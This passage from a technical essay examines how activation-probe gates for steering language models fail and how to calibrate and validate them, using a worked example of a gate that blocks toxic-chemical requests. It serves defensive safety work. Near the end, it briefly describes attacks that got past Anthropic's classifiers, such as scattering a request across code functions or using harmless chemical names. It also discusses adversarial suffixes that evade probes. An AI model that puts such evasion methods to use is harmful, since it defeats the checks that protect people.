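MTK's score therefore mixes the effects of the request and the suffix, much as the score in the example mixes intent and topic. Its AUROC on Llama-2 was still 0.940 with the suffix attached. A developer who can accept a few more false alarms could treat this as a threshold failure and lower the cutoff, but one who must keep false alarms within 5% needs a different score.

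Some influences on a score are accidental. MTK's reference bank for Llama-2 contained three malicious examples with formatting errors, and these often ranked close to SAA prompts. Across 50 random versions of the bank, MTK tended to rank SAA better when the bank contained more of these faulty examples. Replacing them with ordinary malicious prompts lowered the AUROC for SAA.

### Inputs far from all the training data

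A developer could have anticipated and collected the kinds of inputs in both examples so far. A gate also has to act on inputs unlike any in its data. A linear detector computes s = w·x + b, where x is the input's activation and w and b are learned. A cutoff on s divides the space of activations into two regions along a flat boundary, and both regions extend without limit beyond the training examples.

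Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013), in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, described this problem for image classifiers. They use "open space" for the region far from known data, where a classifier has no good basis for assigning a label. Their measure of open-space risk is

R(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx,

where f(x) is 1 if the classifier gives x the positive label and 0 otherwise, O is the open space, and S is a large ball that contains O and the positive training examples. The ratio is the share of the positively labelled region that lies in open space. For a linear classifier it is close to 1, because the training examples occupy only a small part of the half-space that gets the positive label.

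Scheirer and colleagues proposed adding a second boundary parallel to the first, so that the classifier gives the positive label only to inputs between the two. A gate built this way would fire only when the score is between two cutoffs. An input with an implausibly high score would no longer trigger it. But the region between the boundaries still extends without limit in every direction parallel to them, so an unfamiliar input with a score between the cutoffs would still trigger the gate.

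Open-space risk also counts only wrong firings, so a gate that abstains on everything far from its data has zero risk, no matter how many attacks it misses.

Nonlinear detectors can also assign high confidence to unfamiliar inputs. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this for ReLU networks, a common kind of neural network that divides the input space into a finite number of regions and applies one linear formula in each. If an input x is multiplied by an ever larger number α, it eventually enters one region and stays there. From then on, the gap between the scores of any two classes changes in proportion to α, so for almost every x the network's confidence in one class approaches 100%. For example, if the gap in a two-class network is 0.5α, confidence is 62% at α = 1 and 99.3% at α = 10.

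Declining to classify low-confidence inputs does not help here, because the network's confidence is high. Hein and colleagues contrast this with radial basis function networks, whose output depends on the distance from stored examples. Far from every stored example, such a network gives each of K classes a probability of about 1/K. A later paper, *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023), gives the network an extra class that outweighs the original ones far from the data.

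The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, and language-model activations apparently can't. Dalili and colleagues measured the lengths of last-token activations in four models and found that the standard deviation within a layer was only 2.5% to 7.3% of the mean. When activations have nearly constant length, a linear probe's score has a maximum, however unfamiliar the prompt.

The prompt's activation can still point in an unfamiliar direction. If two activations each have a cosine of 0.3 with a probe's direction, the cosine between them can be anything from 0.3² − (1 − 0.3²) = −0.82 to 1, so they may point the same way or be as much as 145 degrees apart. A gate that uses only the score treats them alike, even if one is close to the training examples and the other resembles none of them. A support check, such as the one in COBRAS, can distinguish them.

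An unfamiliar input may be harmless, and the detector may still classify it correctly. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction for models that classify rows of tabular data. Tests that look only for changes in the inputs also raise alarms when the model's accuracy is unaffected. The paper's alternative briefly retrains the last part of the model to contradict its original predictions on a new batch while staying accurate on a set of known examples. If the retrained model can do both easily, the original was probably unreliable on that batch.

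On 14 datasets, this method detected harmful shifts at least as well as existing methods and raised fewer false alarms on harmless shifts. However, it tests whole batches, while a gate has to handle each request separately.

### Separate decisions for each neuron

A gate can use more of the information in an activation than a single score preserves. *GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) keeps an ordinary gate for the whole activation but adds a decision for each neuron, meaning each number in the activation. It steers a neuron only if the neuron passes two checks.

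In the first check, before deployment, the software computes the probability that each neuron's value is higher on an undesired example, such as toxic text, than on a desired one. It keeps the neuron only if this probability, called the AUROC, is more than seven standard deviations from 0.5, the value for an uninformative neuron. With 700 examples of each kind, the AUROC must be below about 0.39 or above about 0.61.

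The second check runs while the model writes. The software has already fitted one bell curve to the neuron's values on undesired text and another to its values on desired text. It steers the neuron only if the current value is more probable under the undesired curve. The steering step becomes

h ← h + α · g(h) · (m₁ ⊙ m₂(h)) ⊙ v,

where g is the ordinary gate, v is the steering vector, α sets the strength, m₁ and m₂ contain a 1 for each neuron that passes the check and a 0 for each that fails, and ⊙ multiplies the lists neuron by neuron.

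Fereidouni and colleagues added these checks to CAST and to DSAS, a method by Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues that scales steering with a probe's output. They looked for the lowest toxicity each version could reach without raising perplexity by more than 5% or lowering MMLU performance by more than 3%. On Gemma-3 4B, 6.52% of continuations were toxic without steering. DSAS alone reduced this to 3.52%, and adding the checks reduced it to 0.48%. For CAST, the corresponding figures were 3.70% and 2.14%. The researchers chose each steering strength after seeing the results, so these figures may slightly overstate the reductions. They also tested only two small models.

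Much of the benefit probably comes from doing less damage when the main gate fires. The neuron checks are too unreliable to replace that gate. For example, a neuron's value might average 0 on desired text and 1 on undesired text, with a standard deviation of 1. The neuron passes the second check whenever its value is above 0.5, which happens on 31% of desired text.

The check also assumes that desired and undesired text are equally common, which the researchers acknowledge is a limitation. If only one token in 1,000 were undesired, the neuron's value would have to exceed about 7.4 before a token was more likely to be undesired than desired.

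The second check also does not detect unfamiliar values. A value of 50 would pass it, although that value is implausible under both curves. An alternative rule, which steers a neuron only if its value is within 2.5 standard deviations of the undesired average, would reject a value of 50. But when each was the only neuron check added to DSAS on Gemma-3, this rule left 3.80% of continuations toxic, compared with 1.26% for the second check. The experiments did not test which is safer on inputs far from the contrast data. All the statistics come from the same examples as the steering vector, so a distribution shift could affect both the neuron checks and the steering.

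### Requiring two signals to agree

A simpler way to add a dimension is to require two scores each to pass its own cutoff before the gate fires. The false-positive rate is then at most the smaller of the two detectors' rates. If one detector fires on 5% of benign inputs and another on 2%, they fire together on at most 2%, and on 0.1% if their errors are independent.

The gate also misses harmful inputs that only one detector catches. If the two detectors catch 90% and 80% of harmful inputs, the gate catches between 70% and 80%, and 72% if their errors are independent.

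Whether two cutoffs are better than one depends on the type of failure. Suppose two independent signals each have a standard deviation of 1, with a mean of 0 on benign inputs and 2 on harmful ones. The table compares three gates, each with a 1% false-positive rate at calibration. The last column shows how each gate performs on a new kind of benign input that raises the first signal by 3 and leaves the second unchanged.

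| The gate fires when | Detection | False positives on the new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| The first signal passes a 1% cutoff | 37% | 75% |
| The sum of the signals passes a 1% cutoff | 69% | 42% |
| Each signal passes its own 10% cutoff | 58% | 9.6% |

Adding the signals and using one cutoff detects the most as long as nothing shifts. After the shift, a very high first signal can push the sum over the cutoff on its own. Separate cutoffs prevent this because the second signal must also pass its own cutoff, which happens on only 10% of benign inputs.

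This protection disappears if the same change raises both signals. Two probes trained on the same harmful technical prompts might both respond to technical vocabulary, so a scientist's question could set off both.

The second signal must also be present in all the targets. In the example with intent and topic, suppose the gate requires high scores from separate intent and topic detectors, each with a 1% false-positive rate. It would rarely fire on a vaccine researcher's requests, but it would detect fewer than 1% of harmful requests phrased in everyday words.

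COBRAS uses a gradual version of this rule. Its alignment score and its support gate both scale the steering, so either can reduce the steering to almost nothing. Adding the support gate lowered its TruthfulQA score by about three points.

If two detectors miss different attacks, it may be better to fire when either score passes its threshold. The combined false-positive rate is then at most the sum of the two rates, and detection is at least as high as that of the better detector. On Llama-2, at thresholds set for a 1% false-positive budget, MTK flagged 1.4% of benign prompts and no SAA prompts, while windowed perplexity flagged 0.6% of benign prompts and every SAA prompt. A gate that fired on either score would have caught every SAA prompt with a false-positive rate of at most 2.0%.

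### When one cutoff is enough

One cutoff can work well if the inputs in use come from the same source as the calibration set and little besides the thing being detected raises the score. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) reports an example from image recognition. The researchers randomly split their data in half 200 times, each time setting a cutoff on one half to meet a target miss rate and testing it on the other. In all 18 combinations of detector, alarm rule and target miss rate, the average miss rate was at or just below the target.

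The theory predicts this result because random halves of the same data are exchangeable, so we can infer little from it about a camera in a new place. Each detector also needed its own cutoff. With the rule that uses the highest score in an image, the typical cutoff for a 5% miss rate was 0.277 for one detector and 0.420 for the other.

The LASR monitor for predicting refusals also stayed within its false-positive budgets. Gao found that 207 of the 969 test requests had appeared in the published training data, which could have inflated the result. On the 762 requests that were not in that data, the activation probe's false-positive rates were still within budget, at 1.8% for the 5% budget and 6.4% for the 10% budget.

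A developer can also accept a single cutoff if the gate's purpose is to detect a topic. For example, a service that declines every question about explosives doesn't need to separate topic from intent. A single cutoff may also be acceptable if wrong firings do little harm.

In the other cases, setting separate cutoffs depends largely on whether the developer can measure what changes the scores. Prompt length is known before a probe runs, so long prompts could have their own cutoff. The 20-head MultiMax probe missed none of the long attacks, which suggests that a developer could raise its cutoff for long prompts. A separate cutoff would not fix the linear probe, whose averaging dilutes long attacks. For deception probes, even the labels are disputed, so a developer can't simply sort the inputs and calibrate each group.

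Separate cutoffs also require more data. Gao notes that meeting a budget across all benign tasks does not ensure that each group of tasks meets it, and that a developer could require every group to do so. At a 5% budget and 95% confidence, each group would then need at least 59 independent benign tasks. AgentDojo has four groups, so it would need at least 236 tasks, but Gao had 100.

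## How to validate a gate before it is trusted

A developer could have caught many of the failures in the six cases before release by testing on the right inputs in the right order. Suppose a company runs a general assistant that handles 100,000 conversations a day, and has trained a probe to detect requests for help making toxic chemicals. When the gate fires, the software steers the model towards refusing for the rest of the conversation.

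### Setting the unit and the budget

The company first has to define what counts as one false alarm. The probe scores every message, but the steering stays on once it starts, so the company scores each conversation as one unit, using its highest message score, as Gao did with agents' tasks.

The company allows the gate to fire on 1% of benign conversations, or about 1,000 a day. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful and the gate detects 80% of those, it will fire correctly eight times a day, or once for about every 125 false alarms. The company accepts this because a single harmful answer could lead to deaths.

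Because an overall budget doesn't protect small groups, the company adds a limit of 5% for benign chemistry conversations, which make up about 2% of its traffic. It also requires the gate to detect at least 80% of harmful ones.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tried many thresholds for a pair of classifiers that guard a Claude model, one reading prompts and the other answers. They chose those that caught the most jailbreaks within three limits on false positives. The rate could rise by at most 0.5% on multi-turn WildChat conversations and by at most 5% on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse. On single-turn WildChat prompts, the rate itself had to stay at or below 5%.

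The company writes its targets down before it sees any results. Otherwise it could easily persuade itself later that 1.5% is close enough.

### Listing what else could raise the score

Next, the company looks for every difference other than harm between its harmful and harmless training examples. Technical vocabulary, length, language, writing style and format all caused problems in earlier cases, as did the model's tendency to refuse.

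A crude classifier can help find differences in vocabulary. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise high-stakes conversations, in which a wrong answer could cause real harm. GPT-4o wrote about 8,000 training examples. The researchers then trained a classifier that saw only the words in each example, ignoring their order, and removed the examples it classified most confidently. The finished probe still flagged "I took my food delivery via the emergency exit" as high-stakes. A developer who has filtered the training data therefore still needs to test whether the probe relies on vocabulary.

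### Benign groups that differ in one way

The company takes 500 everyday questions and rewrites each five times, changing one factor each time. It uses a provisional threshold at which the detector fires on 1% of its benign training examples.

| Version | Example | Firings out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | How do I get a wine stain out of a shirt? | 2 |
| Chemical vocabulary | Which oxidising agents break down the pigments in a wine stain? | 70 |
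| Long | The original question after a 50-page report | 4 |
| Another language | The original question in Polish | 3 |
| Fiction | A character in a story asks the original question | 9 |
| Alarming words | How do I kill a wine stain? | 6 |

The task is much the same in every version of the questions, so the vocabulary causes the jump from 2 firings to 70. A random sample of 3,000 conversations would show this less clearly because only about 60 would be about chemistry, and eight or so firings among them would barely stand out.

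The company then checks whether this is a threshold failure or a score failure. When it raises the threshold until the gate fires on only 1% of the chemical versions, detection of harmful requests falls from 85% to 30%. Changing the threshold alone would leave far too many harmful requests undetected, so the company adds benign chemistry conversations to the training data and retrains the probe.

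Anthropic's classifiers show why it matters to measure false positives separately for different kinds of requests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) compared a probe with a classifier made from a small language model, with both thresholds set to flag 0.1% of WildChat. The probe stopped nearly as many jailbreaks as the classifier but flagged more benign scientific requests. A developer who looked only at the WildChat rate would have missed that difference.

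Testing one factor at a time will miss some problems that arise only when factors combine, as in a long document full of chemical terms. Five factors have 32 combinations, and testing each with 500 questions would take 16,000 questions. So the company tests a few combinations that seem likely and relies on later steps to find problems in the rest.

### Collecting inputs that resemble deployment

The company now needs ordinary conversations from its own service. Its privacy policy lets software record scores but does not let staff read most conversations, so it cannot label them. For placing the threshold, this matters less than one might expect, because nearly all the traffic is benign. If a share π of conversations is harmful and the gate fires on a share F of all traffic, then

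false-positive rate = (F − π × detection rate) / (1 − π).

With π at one in 10,000 and F at 1%, the false-positive rate must be between 0.99% and 1.00%, whatever the detection rate. This shortcut fails when targets are common. In the robot benchmark, for instance, more than half of the episodes ended in failure, so one could learn little about false alarms from unlabelled episodes.

Unlabelled traffic also can't provide the detection rate. A sample of 3,000 conversations would probably contain no harmful ones, so the company pays testers to write attacks. It keeps 200 of these attacks out of training for the final test.

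A few labelled examples from deployment can improve the detector itself. McKenzie and colleagues tested their probes on six datasets unlike the synthetic training data. Adding 32 labelled examples from the target dataset raised the mean AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and adding 256 raised it above 0.97, which was higher than the score of a prompted 70-billion-parameter language model. Before adaptation, the probes caught only about 43% of high-stakes cases at a 1% false-positive rate. A probe with an AUROC of 0.97 could still miss every high-stakes case at that rate, so a developer should measure detection again after adapting a probe.

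The company can copy only part of this method. A random sample of 256 conversations from its service would probably contain no harmful ones. It can adapt the probe to its benign traffic using conversations that volunteers share, but its harmful examples still come from testers.

Examples from one unfamiliar source can sometimes help a gate handle another. *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020) trained a second model to predict a question-answering system's errors, so that the system could decline questions it was likely to get wrong. The second model learned from familiar questions and some from a different dataset. The test mixed familiar questions with others from a dataset that neither model had seen. At 80% accuracy, the system could answer 56% of questions, compared with 48% when it relied on its own probabilities. This is encouraging for unforeseen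 inputs, though the unfamiliar inputs were all still questions about a passage of text.

### When moving the threshold is enough

Sometimes a detector transfers well but its threshold does not. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (Lavi, Milo and Geva, 2026) studies questions paired with a passage that may not contain the answer. Its detector scores inputs along a direction computed as the difference between a model's average activations on unanswerable and answerable questions.

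With Llama-3-8B, the researchers took a direction and threshold from SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages, and applied them to MuSiQue, whose questions require several steps of reasoning. The detector flagged 97.9% of the unanswerable questions but also, judging from the reported F1 scores, about 84% of the answerable ones. After the researchers reset the threshold on MuSiQue's validation data, those rates fell to 76.7% and about 23%.

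In the other test, the threshold was too high. A detector built on MuSiQue flagged only 18.5% of unanswerable SQuAD questions at its original threshold, but 78.1% after recalibration. The detector's direction did not change in either test.

Recalibration improved results by between 2.7% and 23.7%, depending on the dataset, and brought them to within an average of 2.6% of those from a direction built on the same data. On the three datasets where the direction already transferred better than a trained classifier, recalibration increased its lead only from 8.1% to 9.7%. On CREPE, a set of forum questions with false assumptions, F1 never rose above 62%, even with recalibration.

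These thresholds balance the two kinds of error on data where half the questions are unanswerable. A false-positive rate of 23% would be far too high for the company's gate. The researchers also used 800 labelled examples per dataset, many more than the 32 that helped McKenzie and colleagues.

### Fixing the threshold

The company draws 6,000 conversations at random from one week of traffic, each from a different user, and uses half to set the threshold. For a 1% budget at 95% confidence, the order-statistic rule sets the threshold at the 21st-highest of the 3,000 scores, so 20 conversations (0.67%) score above it. This rate is below 1% to allow for sampling error, and the gap would shrink with more data.

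The other 3,000 conversations are for the test. If the true rate is r, the 95% margin of error with n conversations is roughly

1.96 √(r(1 − r)/n).

| Benign conversations | Expected firings at a 1% rate | Margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3 | ±1.1 |
| 1,000 | 10 | ±0.6 |
| 3,000 | 30 | ±0.4 |
| 10,000 | 100 | ±0.2 |
| 30,000 | 300 | ±0.1 |

The relative precision of a measured firing rate depends mainly on the number of firings. A company with a budget of 0.1% would need about 30,000 conversations to get the same relative precision that 3,000 give at 1%.

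### Reweighting old calibration data

Suppose the company also plans an edition for chemistry students, where it expects 40% of conversations to be about chemistry. The edition has no traffic yet, so the company must calibrate the gate on 3,000 conversations, only 5% of which are about chemistry. If the gate wrongly fires on 3% of chemistry conversations and 0.5% of others, its false-positive rate would be about 0.6% on the calibration set and 1.5% in the new edition.

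Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give a correction. Each calibration input xᵢ gets a weight w(xᵢ), equal to how common such inputs are in the new setting divided by how common they are in the old one. Here a chemistry conversation has a weight of 0.40/0.05 = 8, and any other has a weight of 0.60/0.95, or about 0.63. For a new input x, the threshold is the lowest score t for which

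Σ w(xᵢ) / (Σⱼ w(xⱼ) + w(x)) ≥ 1 − budget,

where the upper sum covers only the calibration inputs with scores of t or less. If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary conformal rule.

Heavy weights make the data less informative. A common measure of the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is about 840 here, so the 3,000 conversations give about as much precision as 840 conversations from the new edition would.

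The correction fails if the calibration set contains no chemistry conversations. Reweighting the other conversations can't show how the probe scores chemistry, so the false-positive rate for 40% of the traffic could be anything from 0% to 100%. In the exact method, a new chemistry conversation would have an infinite weight and an infinite threshold, so the gate would never fire on it. But developers usually have to estimate the weights, often with a classifier that tells old inputs from new ones. This classifier can give a finite weight to an input with no counterpart in the calibration set, and the gate then uses a threshold that isn't supported by any data.

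The weights must also account for everything that changed. If students ask different chemistry questions from other users, weighting by topic alone will not correct for that difference.

### Testing once

The gate fires on 17 of the 3,000 test conversations, or 0.57%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3% to 0.9%, so the gate stays within the overall budget. Only about 60 of these conversations concern chemistry, too few to check the 5% limit, so the company tests 500 new benign chemistry questions. The gate fires on 15 of them, or 3%, with an interval from 1.7% to 4.9%. It detects 164 of the 200 attacks, or 82%, with an interval from about 76% to 87%. The company therefore can't be sure that the true detection rate is above 80%, even for attacks like these.

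The company must not use this test to choose between versions of the gate. Suppose it tried 20 versions, each with a true false-positive rate of 1%, and kept the one that fired least often. If the versions' errors were independent, the chosen version's measured rate would typically be about 0.66%. Researchers often choose settings this way. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, chose the weights for combining two classifiers by minimising successful attacks on their test set, although equal weights did almost as well.

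Wrong labels can also distort the result. When Lavi and colleagues examined 100 of their detector's apparent errors, they judged that 26 had incorrect labels. Anyone who corrects labels should check a sample of the apparent successes too, because checking only the errors can never make the detector look worse.

### Comparing the gate with a random one

A gate can appear to help simply because it makes an intervention less frequent. To rule this out, a developer can compare it with a gate that intervenes equally often but at random. If the real gate does no better, its detector adds nothing useful.

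Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, used this control on a method that shortens a model's reasoning. VERS steers the model at paragraph breaks so that it continues with a solution instead of stopping to check it. This saves tokens, but it can remove checks that would have turned a wrong answer into a right one. Vitenko therefore trained a probe to predict when such a check was about to start. When the probe's score was high, the software withheld steering at that paragraph break and the next three.

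The probe had an AUROC of 0.84. The control withheld steering in blocks of the same length that started at random. Both versions left about 28% of paragraph breaks unsteered. The test used 400 hard mathematics questions with four attempts at each.

| | Probe gate | Random gate |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.75% | 87.75% |
| Tokens saved | 20.1% | 29.5% |
| Useful checks per solution | 0.48 | 0.24 |
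| Redundant checks per solution | 7.6 | 2.9 |

The difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to +0.6 points. The random gate clearly saved more tokens.

With steering at every eligible break, the model made 0.115 useful checks per solution. Without the random-skipping control, an increase to 0.48 would have looked like a fourfold success, but skipping at random achieved half of that. The probe found more useful checks than chance, but it let through even more redundant ones. Useful checks followed only about 0.5% of paragraph breaks. On unsteered solutions, the probe caught 36.6% of these checks by flagging 10% of breaks, so only about 2% of its flags can have been correct.

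The random-gate control is less demanding for the company's gate, because a random gate that fired on 0.57% of conversations would stop about 0.57% of attacks. A keyword filter for chemical terms is a better comparison. When the company sets the filter to fire on the same share of benign conversations, it detects 51% of the attacks. The probe detects 82%, which is clearly better, but subject matter alone could account for much of that figure.

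### Testing what the steering does

A gate that seldom fires can hide the effects of bad steering, so the company also tests the model with steering switched on for every input. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) divides such tests by the kind of specificity they measure. General specificity means that steering leaves fluency and unrelated abilities intact. Control specificity means that it also preserves behaviour close to its target. Robust specificity means that this related behaviour survives unusual inputs, such as jailbreaks.

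Goyal and Daumé steered four models to stop refusing harmless questions but keep refusing harmful ones. The steering data included examples of refusals of harmful questions. The table shows results for a vector computed as a difference of averages. Safety is the percentage of answers that a harm classifier did not flag, and changes are in percentage points.

| Model | Harmless questions answered | MMLU accuracy | Safety on plain harmful requests | Safety with a jailbreak added |
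|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | +8 | −7 | −4 | from 55 to 27 |
| Qwen 7B | +10 | −3 | −2 | from 60 to 44 |
| Llama 3B | +32 | +1 | −8 | from 92 to 77 |
| Gemma 2B | +18 | 0 | +4 | from 60 to 44 |

Steering reduced safety only slightly on plain harmful requests but by 15 to 28 points with jailbreaks, so a developer who tested only plain requests would have missed the larger losses. Even with a method designed to keep the steering separate from the model's refusals, safety fell by 9 to 25 points. In a second set of experiments, steering that made models follow the text they were given also made them easier to distract with irrelevant text.

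Goyal and Daumé suggest that steering Qwen to answer harmless requests also affected harmful requests with a jailbreak because the two lay close together in its activations. They steered every input, but a gate that fired only on harmless-looking requests would probably have the same weakness.

The company steers the model towards refusal, so it needs to know whether steering still works on disguised requests. The gate detects 164 of the 200 attacks (82%), but the steered model answers 14 of those, so the whole system stops 150 (75%). A fixed refusal message in place of steering would have stopped all 164.

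### Running the gate without letting it act

The company next runs the gate on live traffic for a month as a shadow deployment, meaning the software records when the gate would have fired but does not intervene.

Anthropic's published rates show how much such measurements can differ between versions of a safeguard. The 2025 rows come from Sharma and colleagues and the 2026 rows from Cunningham and colleagues.

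| Version | Share of live traffic refused |
|---|---|
| 2025: prototype for testing by attackers | about 44% |
| 2025: improved version | about 1.74% |
| 2025: version for chemical weapons | 0.38% more than without the classifiers |
| 2026: separate input and output classifiers | 0.073% |
| 2026: one classifier that reads prompt and answer together | 0.038% |
| 2026: small classifier, then a larger one | 0.036% |
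| 2026: probe, then a probe and classifier combined | 0.050% |

The prototype resisted attackers well but was unusable as a product. Even 0.38% was high enough to limit deployment, according to Cunningham and colleagues, which suggests that the company's 1% budget is generous. The 0.38% figure represents about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 0.6%.

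The last row comes from a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which refused very little of it. The 2026 percentages are shares of all traffic and include correct refusals, so wrong refusals made up at most 0.05% of traffic.

Cunningham and colleagues set the first two 2026 systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, and both refused less than that on live traffic. The thresholds in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* flagged more than intended when they were moved from WildChat to LMSYS. A developer therefore can't assume in advance whether a threshold set on public conversations will be too cautious or too lenient.

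In the company's trial, the gate would have fired on 1.3% of conversations, more than twice the rate in the test. With users' permission, staff read 300 of the flagged conversations. In 170 of them, someone had pasted in a safety data sheet, a long document about handling a chemical. The test sample came from one week in August, before a chemicals distributor with 2,000 employees signed up in September. Long documents and chemical terms had each caused few firings of the retrained probe on their own, but the combination caused many.

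Nobody at the company had foreseen this problem, but they found it in the trial before any user was wrongly refused. The company adds safety data sheets to the benign training data, retrains the probe, and sets a new threshold. It then tests on fresh conversations, because it has already used the old ones to make decisions.

A shadow deployment is much worse at finding missed attacks. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, staff could read thousands of unflagged conversations without finding an attack. They can improve their chances by reading conversations that scored just below the threshold, but they will still miss attacks with very low scores. A second detector of a different kind can help find those.

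### Releasing the gate and watching for drift

Users can't react to a gate that never acts, so attackers begin to adapt only after release. Paid testers can give some idea of what to expect. In the 2026 Anthropic study, testers spent about 1,700 hours attacking the final system in roughly 198,000 attempts. They found one serious weakness, an attack that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. The older two-classifier system had 13 such weaknesses in 695,000 attempts.

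This is promising but limited evidence of an improvement. At the older system's rate, 198,000 attempts would yield about 3.7 serious weaknesses on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The outcome also depends on who is attacking. Bounty programme testers found no attack that worked on every question against the version with a small classifier followed by a larger one, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort.

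New attacks may also exploit something the original tests never varied. Some attackers scattered the words of a harmful request across functions in a block of code, then told the model to reassemble them. Others had the model use harmless names for dangerous chemicals, so that its answer looked innocent to a classifier that had no access to the prompt. Changing the threshold could not have fixed this, so the remedy was a classifier that reads the prompt and the answer together.

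After its second test, the company releases the gate to a small share of users, then to everyone. At a firing rate of 0.6%, it expects about 600 firings a day. If only chance caused the count to vary, most days would have between 550 and 650 firings. But weekends and school terms also affect traffic, so the company bases its warning limits on the daily variation during the trial.

A rise in firings could mean more false alarms or more attacks, so staff read a small random sample each week. The total could also stay steady while false alarms rise on one topic and fall on another, or while attackers find a way past the gate. So the company also tracks firings by topic, language and length, and pays testers to keep attacking the gate.

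The developer repeats the calibration and tests whenever it updates the assistant, because the probe reads the model's activations and retraining can change them even if users send the same messages.
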